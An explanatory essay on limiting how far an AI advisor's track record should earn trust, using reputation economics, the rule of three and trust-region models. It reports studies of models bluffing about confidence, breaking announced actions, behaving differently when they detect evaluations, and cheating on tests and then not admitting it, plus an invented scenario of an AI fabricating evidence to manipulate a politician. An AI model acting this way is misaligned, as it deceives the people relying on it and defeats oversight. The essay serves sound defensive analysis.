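# Capping how much reliance a track record can earn an AI advisor

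## What is being capped, and why a good record leaves the question open

An AI advisor recommends an action or forecasts an outcome, and someone else makes the decision. People increasingly consult AI advisors on important matters. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a short research note, raises the possibility that if AI speeds up technological change, people will need AI advice just to understand events, and that those who rely on it more will do better and gain outsized influence. The note's draft guidance treats the AI as an advisor and leaves the decision to the user.

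People who take advice from an AI but make the final decision themselves have to choose how much weight to give the advice, and they usually go by experience. If the AI has been right many times on questions they can check, they come to trust it on questions that nobody can check in advance, including some that allow no second try. A cap on reliance is a rule that limits how far that trust can extend, however good the past answers were.

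A hypothetical agency makes 100 decisions a year with the help of an AI advisor. Ninety-nine are routine, and each gains 1 unit of benefit when the agency follows the advice. The remaining decision is irreversible. Following the advice on it gains 20 units if the advice is sound and loses 1,000 if the advice is treacherous. The advisor has made 1,000 correct forecasts, and it now recommends the irreversible step.

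The agency is the principal, the person or body that takes the advice and bears the result. The 1,000 forecasts make up the advisor's track record, which includes only past answers that somebody later checked for correctness. Reliance is how far a recommendation changes what the principal does. It is high if the agency scraps a settled plan on the advisor's word, and very low if the agency was going to take the recommended step anyway. The stake is what the principal loses if it follows advice that proves bad, which is 1,000 units for the irreversible step. A cap is any rule that limits reliance however good the track record is. Starting cautiously and trusting the advisor a little more after each success may be sensible, but it isn't a cap, because enough successes will eventually remove every limit.

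### Error and betrayal

Sometimes an advisor does its best and still gets the answer wrong. A track record measures this kind of failure well, as long as the new questions resemble the old ones. Some economic models of reputation cover only this kind of failure. *Reputation without a Control Group* (2026), for example, models an adviser whose diagnostic ability is either high or low. Nobody knows which, including the adviser, and her reputation is the shared belief about the quality of her assessments, not about her honesty.

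Bad advice can also come from an advisor that knows the right answer and recommends something else. A strategic advisor advises well until a decision is worth exploiting. Until then, its record looks the same as that of an honest advisor of equal ability, so counting correct answers cannot tell the two apart. The agency's 1,000 forecasts are strong evidence of competence, and they are also evidence against a saboteur too impatient to pass up a gain of 1 unit. They are much weaker evidence against a saboteur that is waiting for a decision where it can do 1,000 units of damage.

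Even a failure may not settle the question. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who decides task by task whether to pay an AI agent, based on the confidence the agent reports. The agent may be honest or strategic, and its ability varies separately. If the user takes every report to be honest, a failure after a confident report looks like bad luck, so a strategic agent can bluff without harming its reputation for honesty. Honest reporting is therefore never an equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that neither side would gain by changing) in the paper's two-period game. Arghal and colleagues also put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that, by those figures, it would probably fail. The model was bluffing for fees, which is far from sabotage, but a user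 would have had trouble telling its bluffs from ordinary mistakes.

Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, found a similar problem in financial markets. Because insiders' information is noisy, investors cannot easily tell whether an announcement that proved wrong was also dishonest, so an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without being fully exposed.

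Checking the advice against established facts offers limited protection, because false advice can agree with them. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) gives an example, restated here with 100 patients. The principal knows that a risky treatment helps 40 of them and harms the other 60, and scores +1 for treating a patient it helps and −1 for treating a patient it harms. A new attribute divides the patients into groups of 40 and 60, and the principal asks the AI how the attribute relates to benefit. Suppose the treatment helps everyone in the smaller group and nobody in the larger one. An honest AI reports this, and the principal scores +40. A misaligned AI reports that the treatment helps two thirds of the larger group and nobody in the smaller. Two thirds of 60 is 40, so the report matches the number of patients the principal already knew would benefit. The principal treats the larger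 group and scores −60.

### Sobel's theory of credibility

The economist Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) explains why a hostile party would be helpful for so long. In it, someone must decide whether to trust another party whose motives are uncertain. An enemy would offer the same assurances as a friend, so only conduct can communicate reliability. The other party therefore benefits from building a reputation by repeatedly supplying accurate and valuable information, which explains how long partnerships can hold together without binding contracts. The theory also describes when it is worthwhile to exploit that reputation. In the models that Sobel's paper started, as Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) summarises them, a hostile advisor sometimes tells the truth to build its reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

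The choice depends on whether the advisor would gain more from a betrayal now or from continued trust later. It gains more from betrayal when the stakes of the present decision are unusually high, or when little time remains to benefit from trust.

*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) works through a case with a fixed end, in which a board fills a post, such as the chair of a trade union club, in each of five periods. A dull candidate is always worth 0.5 to the board. An efficient candidate is worth 1 if he follows the policy the board wants and 0 if he follows the opposite one, and the board thinks there is a one-third chance that he shares its aims. For a single period the board would pick the dull candidate, because a one-third chance of 1 is worth less than a certain 0.5. Over five periods there is an equilibrium in which the board picks the efficient candidate in each of the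 first four. He serves the board well in the first three whatever his aims. If he is hostile, he defects with probability one half in the fourth period and for certain in the fifth.

The board's beliefs along the way matter most when reading a track record. After three periods of perfect service, the board still puts the chance that he is a friend at one third, where it began, because a friend and an enemy would have acted alike. The fourth period is the first in which an enemy might act differently, so good conduct then raises the chance to one half.

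The board is still right to hire him. On these numbers, it can expect about 4.2 units over the five periods, against 2.5 from the dull candidate. The board can withstand a betrayal because the stake is the same every time, so one defection loses it one period's income. But at the agency, one betrayal loses as much as 1,000 routine decisions bring in.

Watching an advisor's reputation closely can also discourage honest advice. Morris studies an advisor who wants exactly what the decision maker wants but might be mistaken for someone biased towards one option. In his model, recommending that option lowers her reputation even when the recommendation turns out to be correct. If she cares enough about being heard in future, she will hold back true advice that looks suspicious, and in the extreme case her advice carries no information. But concern for reputation also makes a biased advisor behave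 better for a while, and Morris finds that either effect can dominate.

It is uncertain how far present AI systems resemble Sobel's patient enemy. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language models played six games in groups of five over ten rounds. In every round, each model wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group and then acted. Claude Opus 4.6 did what it had announced in all 1,000 observations of Weakest Link, where the group's reward depends on the member who contributes least. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must make a sacrifice or everyone loses, it broke 61.9% of its announcements. Someone who had watched only Weakest Link would have seen a perfect record over 1,000 observations and had no sign that the model would break most of its announcements in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

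That is evidence that good conduct in one setting need not carry over to another, but not that a model builds trust in order to exploit it later. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 broke 10% of its announcements in the opening round and over 33% a few rounds later, yet hardly any of those breaches appeared in its private plans. A broken announcement also doesn't always hurt anyone. In one game, Llama 4 Maverick repeatedly announced the selfish choice and then made the considerate one.

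### The politician and the aide

A forum post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, sets the problem in a government office. A busy politician has an AI advisor with an excellent record. The politician once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state later spent $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI reports that a longtime aide is secretly working against the politician. The claim is false, but support for it seems to build over a month. The chief of staff mentions that the aide has often been away. The AI fabricates a think tank report in which the aide's foreign policy advice looks poor. Emails from constituents, some of them synthetic, demand action on the issue the aide said to ignore. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI gives the weakest arguments it can find.

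This claim looks no different from the many surprising things the AI reported that proved true. Believing it is also convenient, because the source has been useful before, colleagues trust it too, and a politician who stops to verify everything will move more slowly than rivals who don't. According to the post, such an AI could probably talk most people into something slightly crazy, such as dropping a loyal aide, but the post doesn't claim it could convince them that 1+1=3.

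One commenter objected that decision makers already deal with technical advisors who exaggerate the threats in their own field, and that democracies have survived it. The commenter also thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for what the post describes, which is a temptation to defer to a very competent system. The post's author largely accepted that the argument does not need great persuasive skill, and attributed the influence to a long run of visible successes together with control over what the politician reads. Human experts seldom have that control, and human decision makers have mostly judged for themselves whether an expert was right. The scenario is invented and is not evidence about any existing system. But the commenter's description, if anything, brings it closer to the agency's problem, since deference to proven competence is the reliance that a track record earns.

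### Full trust, no trust and the ground between

If the agency follows every recommendation and the advisor is sound, it gains 119 units a year. If the advisor betrays it on the irreversible decision, the agency has a net loss of 901 units that year. Suppose each of the 1,000 forecasts supported one routine decision. The record then represents about ten years of work and 1,000 units of benefit, and a single betrayal would cancel all of that benefit.

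Ignoring the advisor avoids that loss but gives up 119 units a year if the advisor is sound. It also gives up 99 units a year if the advisor is an enemy, because an enemy gives good routine advice while it is still building its reputation.

Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in a later version of *Friend or Foe*, put the two policies at opposite ends of a line, the distrust point and the reliance point, with other policies in between. In their example of 100 patients, a principal who treats nobody scores 0 for certain. One who commits beforehand to treating exactly 40, and lets the AI choose which, scores between −40 and +40. Committing to 10 narrows the range to between −10 and +10. When the principal knows nothing about how the AI's data relate to benefit, each unit added to the best case adds a unit of loss to the worst. Fixing the number at 40 is still better than believing the AI's report outright,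 which had a worst case of −60 and a best case no higher than +40.

The agency could compromise by taking the advisor's word on routine matters and never on the irreversible one. That yields 99 units a year with either kind of advisor, about 17% less than a sound one could offer, and some agencies should probably do it. But the rule works only if the agency can recognise the dangerous decision when it arrives, and the politician could easily have mistaken dropping an aide for a staffing matter. The rule also prevents the agency from relying on even the best-attested advisor for the decision where sound advice is worth twenty times as much as usual.

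Four kinds of cap are meant to do better. A trust ceiling limits how far a single recommendation can move the principal's belief or action. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) derives a form of this cap in which the principal takes advice at face value within a certain range and treats more extreme advice as if it were at the edge of that range. A rule based on verified stakes lets reliance grow only up to the size of stake at which the advisor's advice has already passed a check against outcomes. Under a requirement of independent confirmation, the principal delays any irreversible step until a second source agrees, one that does not share the advisor's errors, motives or evidence. Conditional predictions replace the recommendation with a forecast of what would follow from each option, and in a decision market people trade on such forecasts and the prices guide the choice.

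## Work out what the record can support

Suppose first that the agency's advisor is honest, so the only danger is that it will be mistaken. A run of correct answers then limits how often it can plausibly be wrong. If it errs with probability p on each question, independently of the others, it gets n answers in a row right with probability (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually reject any error rate that would have produced such a run less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate they cannot reject is the p at which (1 − p)^n = 0.05.

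Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate after n cases without an error. For the agency's 1,000 forecasts, the bound is 0.3%. An advisor with an error rate close to that bound can still have a spotless record. For example, one that gets 1 in 400 answers wrong on average has about an 8% chance of giving 1,000 answers without a mistake.

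Whether 0.3% is low enough depends on what the agency could gain and lose. Let G be the gain if the advice is sound, L the loss if it is bad, and p the chance that it is bad. Following the advice is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average, so the agency should follow it only if L is less than (1 − p)/p times G. If p is 0.3%, L can be up to about 330 times G.

The agency could gain 20 units or lose 1,000 on the irreversible step, so L is only 50 times G. If honest error were the only danger, the agency should take the step, because it could expect to gain about 17 units even with the error rate at its upper bound. About 150 clean forecasts would have been enough to justify the step, and the agency has more than that. But the rule weights every unit equally, so an agency that could not survive losing 1,000 units would want a stricter rule.

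### Why testing cannot support very large stakes

The bound shrinks only in proportion to the number of cases, so a loss ten times as large needs a record ten times as long. Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how anyone could show that a computer system meets the most demanding safety requirements, such as the civil aircraft limit of one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even that limit leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years.

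Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t hours without a failure can give only even odds that it will run for another t hours without one. To give even odds on a billion hours, they would have to watch it for a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years. The same reasoning applies to forecasts. If the agency started with no opinion about its advisor's error rate, 1,000 correct answers would justify about 91% confidence that the next 100 will all be correct, and about 50% confidence that the next 1,000 will be.

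Correcting the advisor after each mistake doesn't remove the difficulty. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini report that a command and control system's total running time in testing was 22 times the expected time to its next failure after the 40th failure, and 70 times after the 130th. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

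A principal can be more confident than the test results alone allow, but the extra confidence has to come from what it believed beforehand. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who wants an even chance that a system will run a million hours without failing, but will test it for only a thousand, more or less has to believe in that chance before the test begins. In other kinds of engineering, such a belief can rest on making a part much stronger than its job requires. Littlewood and Strigini thought software offered much less basis for prior confidence, because it fails on odd combinations of events and not under a stress that engineers can measure and allow for. They also concluded that a good test result combined with a good history for the development method gives better assurance than either alone, but not dramatically better.

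None of this would stop the agency, whose 50-to-1 ratio is well within what 1,000 forecasts can support against honest error.

### Adding the possibility of betrayal

Suppose that before seeing any forecasts, the agency thinks there is a 60% chance that the advisor is honest and able, which for simplicity means always right. It thinks there is a 35% chance that the advisor is honest but unreliable, meaning right 90% of the time, and a 5% chance that it is strategic and waiting for the irreversible decision.

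To update these figures with Bayes' rule, the agency multiplies each probability by the chance that an advisor of that kind would have produced the record, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. An able or strategic advisor would certainly have got all 1,000 forecasts right. An unreliable advisor would have done so with probability 0.9^1000, a number that begins with 45 zeros after the decimal point. The record therefore almost rules out the unreliable type, while the other two keep their original weights of 60 and 5. The chance that the advisor is strategic is now 5/65, or 7.7%.

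| Correct answers in a row | Honest and able | Honest but unreliable | Strategic | Largest loss worth risking, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 35% | 5% | 10.8 |
| 10 | 77.7% | 15.8% | 6.5% | 11.4 |
| 50 | 92.1% | 0.3% | 7.7% | 12.0 |
| 1,000 | 92.3% | 0% | 7.7% | 12.0 |

The last column applies the break-even rule, assuming that a strategic advisor's recommendation is certain to be bad and an unreliable advisor's is bad one time in ten. After 1,000 correct answers, the agency should accept a loss of no more than 12 times the gain. The irreversible step has a loss-to-gain ratio of 50, so the agency should refuse it. Following the advice would lose about 58 units on average, whereas the calculation for honest error alone gave a gain of 17.

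Nearly all of what the agency learns from the 1,000 answers comes from the first 50. Even those do little to raise the loss it can accept in a decision of this kind. With no track record, it could already have accepted a loss of 10.8 times the gain. The record has made the agency much surer that the advisor is competent, but most of the danger came from the strategic type from the beginning.

The agency's alignment probability, meaning its probability that the advisor reports truthfully and is not strategic, falls from 95% to 92.3% after a perfect record. The 95% includes unreliable advisors, because they are still honest. The probability falls because a strategic advisor would produce a perfect record, while many honest advisors would have made a mistake by now.

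Once the record has ruled out the unreliable type, the largest acceptable ratio of loss to gain is the prior probability that the advisor is honest and able divided by the prior probability that it is strategic, here 60/5, or 12. This limit doesn't depend on the number of correct answers. Allowing the able advisor the 0.3% error rate from the rule of three lowers it to about 11.5.

The conclusion depends heavily on the 5%, which is an assumption. If the agency keeps the 60% for an able advisor but starts with less than a 1.2% chance of a strategic one, the irreversible step becomes worth taking. If that chance is below about 0.18%, betrayal matters less than honest error, and the rule of three sets the tighter limit. An estimate of 5% may well be far too high for present systems, but the 1,000 forecasts can't settle the matter, because they are equally likely under both hypotheses.

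### What would make easy answers more informative

The result assumes that a strategic advisor answers easy questions exactly as an honest one does, but an impatient or clumsy one might not. If a strategic advisor gives itself away on each routine question with a small probability q, its chance of producing 1,000 clean answers is (1 − q)^1000. The agency should multiply the 5% by this probability before rescaling.

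If q is 1 in 1,000, about 37% of the original weight is left, and the agency can accept a loss of about 33 times the gain. At 1 in 700, the limit rises to 50 times the gain, just enough for the irreversible step. At 1 in 200, less than 1% of the weight is left, and honest error is the main danger again. So the record could be quite strong evidence against a saboteur with even a slight tendency to slip. But q is hard to know. In Sobel's theory of credibility, the temptation to betray grows with the stakes, so a strategic advisor has least reason to betray on the small, routine questions that make up most records.

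*A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) examines when a firm benefits from imitating an honest one. In its model, a firm announces what it will do and then meets a series of customers, each of whom deals with it once. An honest firm always keeps its word, while an opportunistic firm with the same costs and profits can break it. If customers know that the firm's choices are occasionally restricted, as when a contractor falls ill, a patient firm of either kind can secure nearly as much as it could by binding itself in advance. It may have to keep its word to a limited number of customers who doubt it before later ones believe it. If the firm can always choose freely, there are also equilibria in which customers never trust it and a reputation for honesty brings it no benefit. Imitating an honest party is therefore worthwhile only if others reward it, as an agency does when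 it relies more on its advisor after every success.

A slip also helps only if the agency can recognise it. Arghal and colleagues analyse a game that shows how a user can miss one. A completed task is worth 1 to the user. She can do it herself at a cost of 0.5, or pay an agent 0.1 to attempt it. The agent knows whether its chance of success is 85% or 15%, and reports one of those two figures. She does better by delegating if the true chance is above 60%.

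Honest reporting is not an equilibrium here because a user who believes in it blames failures on bad luck, and does so more readily the better the agent's reputation. Under the usual arrangement, the user delegates only after a confident report. A strategic agent whose reputation would survive one failure then bluffs on every hard task, however patient it is. If one failure would make the user stop trusting it, a patient agent bluffs only some of the time, but more often the more she trusts its honesty and ability.

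Arghal and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, across 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on immediate payment. On hard tasks, it bluffed 56% of the time on average and 90% of the time in the worst combination. Where the theory predicts constant bluffing, it bluffed about 72% of the time, apparently because it underestimated the user's trust.

A user who took these reports at face value would lose 68% of the gains she would have had from delegating to an honest agent. Knowing about the bluffing could not help her recover most of that loss, because about 71% of it arises from reports that no longer separate easy tasks from hard ones. The model also exaggerated on real mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances. When researchers asked for its confidence outside the game, answers it rated at 90% or more were right 87% of the time,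 compared with 74% inside the game.

These results come from a two-round game in which the second round represents the whole future of a longer relationship. The simulated user reasoned perfectly, unlike real people. The researchers also told the model that it was strategic and should maximise its payoff. The experiment is good evidence of how a model can behave when it has a motive to bluff, but the agency cannot use it to estimate how often an advisor has such a motive.

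### Models that recognise tests

The agency cannot get the 5% from the forecasts, so it has to look elsewhere. An obvious place is research in which testers give a model a chance to misbehave. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes one such exercise at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Researchers there had four models act as research assistants inside an AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research. They found no sabotage, but they warned that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident of escaping detection, or only after some other trigger. A strategic advisor would behave that way, so a clean test result has some of the same weakness as the agency's clean record.

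Such tests are less informative if the model can tell that it is in one. Two of the models that Souly and colleagues studied mentioned that they might be in a test in 12.7% to 36.3% of cases. Later models seem to consider this often. AISI describes its more recent tests in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report on the work, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The tests differ too much for these figures to show a trend.

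Anthropic's audits of successive models allow a closer comparison. Using tools that read a model's internal states, Anthropic judged that awareness of a test had shaped some concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The figures appear in a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, in which cheema (2026) criticizes Anthropic for giving little idea of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse.

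A model's guess about what a test is for can raise or lower its score. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models said they were being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 23% of real ones. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but its guess about the test's purpose did matter. Models that correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 23% for those that thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions.

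A small experiment found the more worrying pattern, in which a model behaved better when told it was in a benchmark. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took an illegitimate shortcut in 34% of runs in an environment that tempts models to do so. When one added line stated that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, it took the shortcut in 7% of runs. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative.

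Tests can still be useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out that models which scored better on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. But it would be risky to treat a test score as a model's real rate of misbehaviour.

For the agency, the studies mainly affect the estimate of q, the chance that a strategic advisor slips on a routine question. An advisor that can tell which answers will be checked will behave well on those questions and lose nothing by it, whereas one that can't tell risks exposure whenever it misbehaves. Routine forecasts are about the easiest case to recognise, because everyone knows that events will prove them right or wrong. The studies don't show any model behaving well in order to betray someone later, but they make it harder to assume that such a model would have given itself away within 1,000 forecasts.

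### Checking the record itself

These calculations all assume that the record consists of 1,000 separate, fair trials. The agency should check whether it does, including by asking who chose the questions. In the game that Arghal and colleagues studied, the user learns the outcome only of tasks she delegates. An agent that expects to fail can report low confidence, so that she does the task herself and the failure never enters its record. An advisor that may decline questions, or hedge until nobody acts on its answer, can keep failures off its record in the same way. The agency should therefore count every question it asked, including those that got no usable answer.

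The agency may also have introduced a bias when it picked the advisor. Suppose it tried 20 advisors, each with an error rate of 0.3%. There is a 64% chance that at least one would answer 1,000 questions without a mistake. If the agency hired that one and pointed to its perfect record, it would overstate the evidence.

The advisor should also have reached its correct answers legitimately. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every capability evaluation that AISI examined. AISI ran five leading models 475 times each, and all five cheated, in some cases by looking up the answers online, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When the testers asked, the models admitted to wrongdoing less than half the time. AISI doesn't think they were trying to deceive anyone, but the results still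 overstated what they could do. A forecasting record also overstates an advisor's ability if the outcome was already public when the advisor answered. The agency can guard against this by keeping dated copies of the forecasts and having someone other than the advisor mark them.

The record may contain fewer independent cases than forecasts. Suppose the 1,000 forecasts concern only 50 events, with 20 forecasts about each, and the advisor's answers on any one event tend to be right or wrong together. The agency then has closer to 50 cases than 1,000. By the rule of three, the error rate could be as high as 6%, and the largest acceptable loss falls from 330 times the gain to about 16 times. On those figures, the irreversible step fails the test for honest error alone, even without considering the possibility of betrayal.

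Easy questions inflate a record in a similar way. If always predicting no change would have been right on 990 of the 1,000 questions, only the other 10 tested whether the advisor could predict a change. The rule of three is too rough for so few cases, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26% on the advisor's error rate for such questions. The agency could then accept a loss on them only if it was less than three times the gain.

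The last check is whether the past questions resemble the decision at hand. Littlewood and Strigini say that test results predict reliability only if the test cases are statistically representative of actual use. They note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers had no way to calculate its reliability at one site from its reliability at the other. The agency's advisor has been forecasting routine matters, but it is now recommending an action on a far larger scale, with effects that may take years to appear. The advisor may also be running on a newer version of the model than the one that made most of the forecasts.

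The agency could go through the 1,000 cases and count those that resemble the irreversible step in subject, difficulty and time to outcome. If it finds 12, the upper bound on the error rate is about 22%, and the largest acceptable loss is about 3.5 times the gain. If it finds none, the rule of three gives no bound, and the agency has to judge how well skill at routine forecasts carries over to the irreversible step.

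## Limit how far one recommendation can move a decision

After 1,000 correct forecasts, the agency has an alignment probability of 12/13, or 92.3%. Dworczak and Smolin work out how high a trust ceiling should be for an advisor with a given alignment probability.

In their model, the advisor has information about something the principal doesn't know, such as whether a patient is sick, and reports a probability. With probability α, the advisor is aligned and reports exactly what it believes. Otherwise it is misaligned and may report anything. The principal makes no guess about how a misaligned advisor would behave, so she prepares for the most damaging reports it could send. She picks the rule that maximises

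α × (average payoff if reports are truthful) + (1 − α) × (average payoff if reports are as damaging as possible).

Dworczak and Smolin use the worst case to represent a principal who can't rule out any output. They don't claim that misaligned AI systems try to do as much harm as they can.

They prove that the best rule is always equivalent to a trust region. The principal takes a report inside the region at face value and combines it with her own information by Bayes' rule. If a report falls outside, she acts as if the advisor had reported the nearest belief inside. For a yes-or-no question, the region is a range of probabilities. If it runs from 0.2 to 0.8, she treats a report of 0.97 as 0.8.

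### Why the rule clips extreme reports

Any rule gives the principal a set of possible responses. A misaligned advisor can trigger whichever one it likes by sending the right message, so the harm it can do depends only on which responses are in the set, not on which message leads to each. The principal can therefore match messages to responses in the way that works best with an honest advisor. For each report, she picks the response in the set that would be best if the report were true. This means she acts on the report as stated when she can, and otherwise on the nearest belief she is willing to accept.

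She still has to decide how large the set of responses should be. A larger set lets her make more use of an honest advisor, but it also gives a misaligned one more to exploit. Responses to near-certain reports are the most dangerous to include, because they lead her to disregard her own evidence. A misaligned advisor would readily send such a report, even though an honest one seldom has grounds to.

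Moderate reports are safer because a misaligned advisor gains little from sending them. It does the most damage by pushing the principal as far from the truth as her rule allows, which always means aiming for an edge of the region. When both sides play their best strategies, only an honest advisor sends a report from well inside the region.

### A doctor with an AI reading the X-ray

Dworczak and Smolin apply the model to a doctor who must decide whether to send a patient for more tests. She estimates the chance that the patient is sick from an interview, and an AI estimates it from a preliminary result such as an X-ray. Half of all patients are sick. Each estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and their errors are unrelated. In the simplest version, testing a sick patient and sending a healthy one home are worth the same, and both mistakes are worth nothing.

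If α is 1/2 or less, the doctor should ignore the AI. Above 1/2, the trust region has these edges:

lower edge = [√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)] / 2α

upper edge = 1 − lower edge

The formula sets the lower edge equal to the share of patients with low reports who are sick. For example, an α of 0.75 puts the lower edge at 0.36. Among 1,000 patients, an honest AI reports a probability below 0.36 in about 270 cases, and 18% of those patients are sick. In another 125 cases, a misaligned AI believes the patient is probably sick and sends a low report to mislead the doctor, and 75% of those patients are sick. Of the 395 patients with low reports, 36% are sick, so the doctor is right to read each of these reports as 0.36.

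| Alignment probability | Trust region | Most that a report can multiply the doctor's odds of sickness by | Honest reports that the rule clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 1 | all |
| 0.75 | 0.36 to 0.64 | 1.8 | 72% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 3.2 | 48% |
| 12/13 | 0.21 to 0.79 | 3.7 | 42% |
| 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.92 | 11.2 | 16% |

Suppose the doctor's own estimate is 15% and the AI reports 99%. If she takes the report at face value, the two combine to about 95%, and she orders the tests. If she applies the agency's alignment probability of 12/13, she treats the report as 79%, arrives at about 40%, and doesn't order them. Whatever the AI reports, she won't test a patient if her own estimate is below 21%, and she will test if it is above 79%. Between those figures, the AI's report can still determine whether she tests.

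In this example, clipping only slightly reduces the number of correct decisions, even though it affects 42% of honest reports. The next table gives the number of correct decisions per 1,000 patients under the model's assumptions.

| Doctor's rule | If the AI is honest | If the AI is as damaging as possible | Average at 12/13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the AI | 750 | 750 | 750 |
| Take every report at face value | 833 | 250 | 788 |
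| Clip to 0.21–0.79 | 827 | 523 | 804 |

Clipping loses about six correct decisions with an honest AI and saves 273 with the worst possible one. The loss is small because the doctor usually makes the same choice whether she reads a report as 0.79 or 0.95. At an α of 0.75, taking every report at face value gives 688 correct decisions, which is worse than having no AI, while clipping gives 767.

But a bad advisor can still do harm under the ceiling. With a misaligned AI, the doctor who clips is right 523 times, compared with 750 if she had worked alone. She accepts that risk because she thinks there is a 1-in-13 chance that the AI is misaligned.

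The region need not be symmetrical. If missing a sick patient is worse than testing a healthy one, the whole region moves upward. The doctor then trusts high reports further than before and low ones less. She would already test most patients who might be sick, so a false alarm changes her decision less than false reassurance does. The same reasoning applies to the agency, with a harmful step in place of a sick patient and holding back in place of testing. The agency should trust the advisor's warnings further than its assurances that the step is safe.

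Dworczak and Smolin suggest setting the rule in advance, so nobody has to decide case by case how far to trust a striking report. An organisation could automatically clip reports outside the range, or send them for more tests, a second reading or a person's approval. They point out that hospitals already tend to use imaging AI as a second reader or to rank cases by urgency, and seldom let it decide alone.

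### When the answer is all or nothing

The doctor's decision is yes or no, but she has information of her own, so a clipped report can change her decision for some patients and not for others. A principal with two options and no information of her own can't use a report in this graded way, because it either changes her choice or doesn't. Dworczak and Smolin show that, apart from borderline cases, such a principal should trust every report or none.

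The threshold depends on two averages over all the beliefs the advisor might come to hold. Compare the two options, taking a step and leaving things as they are. For some of the advisor's possible beliefs, the step has a positive expected value. Multiply each of those values by the chance that the advisor holds that belief, and the total is G, the expected gains. L is the same total for the beliefs that make the step a loss, counted as a positive number. The principal should trust the advisor if

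α > max(L, G) / (L + G).

To see why, suppose she follows every recommendation. An honest advisor recommends the step when it is worthwhile, for an average gain of G. A misaligned one recommends it when it is harmful, for a loss of L. Following the advice is therefore worth αG − (1 − α)L. Without the advisor, she could either skip the step every time, which is worth 0, or take it every time, which is worth G − L. Following the advice is better than always skipping the step if α is above L/(L + G), and better than always taking it if α is above G/(L + G). Both conditions must hold, so the threshold is the larger fraction.

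If L and G are equal, the threshold is 50%. It rises to 75% when either is three times the other, to 92.3% at 12 times and to 98% at 50 times. The principal needs a very trustworthy advisor to persuade her to act when losses are much larger than gains, or to stop when gains are much larger than losses.

Suppose the agency knows only that about half of such irreversible steps turn out to be sound. With 20 units to gain and 1,000 to lose, G is 10 and L is 500. The threshold is then 98%. The agency's 92.3% is below that, so it should refuse, as it did in the track-record calculation.

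That answer changes if such steps are usually sound. If the agency believes that more than about 81% of them are, L is less than 12 times G, and by the formula it should trust the advisor. This is because the model assumes that a misaligned advisor can lie about the question it is given but can't choose the question. If harmful steps seldom come up, it seldom has the chance to recommend one. A strategic advisor that makes its own proposals could wait for a harmful step or design one, and then the agency isn't protected by the fact that most such steps are sound. The agency should therefore find out who first raised the idea. If the advisor did, the stricter limit from the track record is safer.

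### How little alignment can be enough

When a question has two possible answers, an advisor that is more likely misaligned than aligned is useless to a principal who expects the worst. If α is 1/2, a misaligned advisor can give the opposite of the right answer. The principal then hears "sick" equally often for sick and healthy patients, so they learn nothing from the answer.

A misaligned advisor has more difficulty making its reports worthless when there are more possible answers. Suppose an outbreak has ten equally likely causes and an honest advisor would know the right one. An advisor with an α of 0.2 names the true cause at least 20% of the time, twice as often as a guess would, however it behaves when misaligned. To make its reports worthless, a misaligned advisor would have to spread its lies so evenly that the named cause was right only 10% of the time, which is possible only if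 α is 0.1 or less.

Dworczak and Smolin prove that the minimum useful alignment probability for N possible states lies between 1/N and 1/2. Its exact value depends on the advisor's information. In one of their examples, it stays at 1/2 no matter how many states there are.

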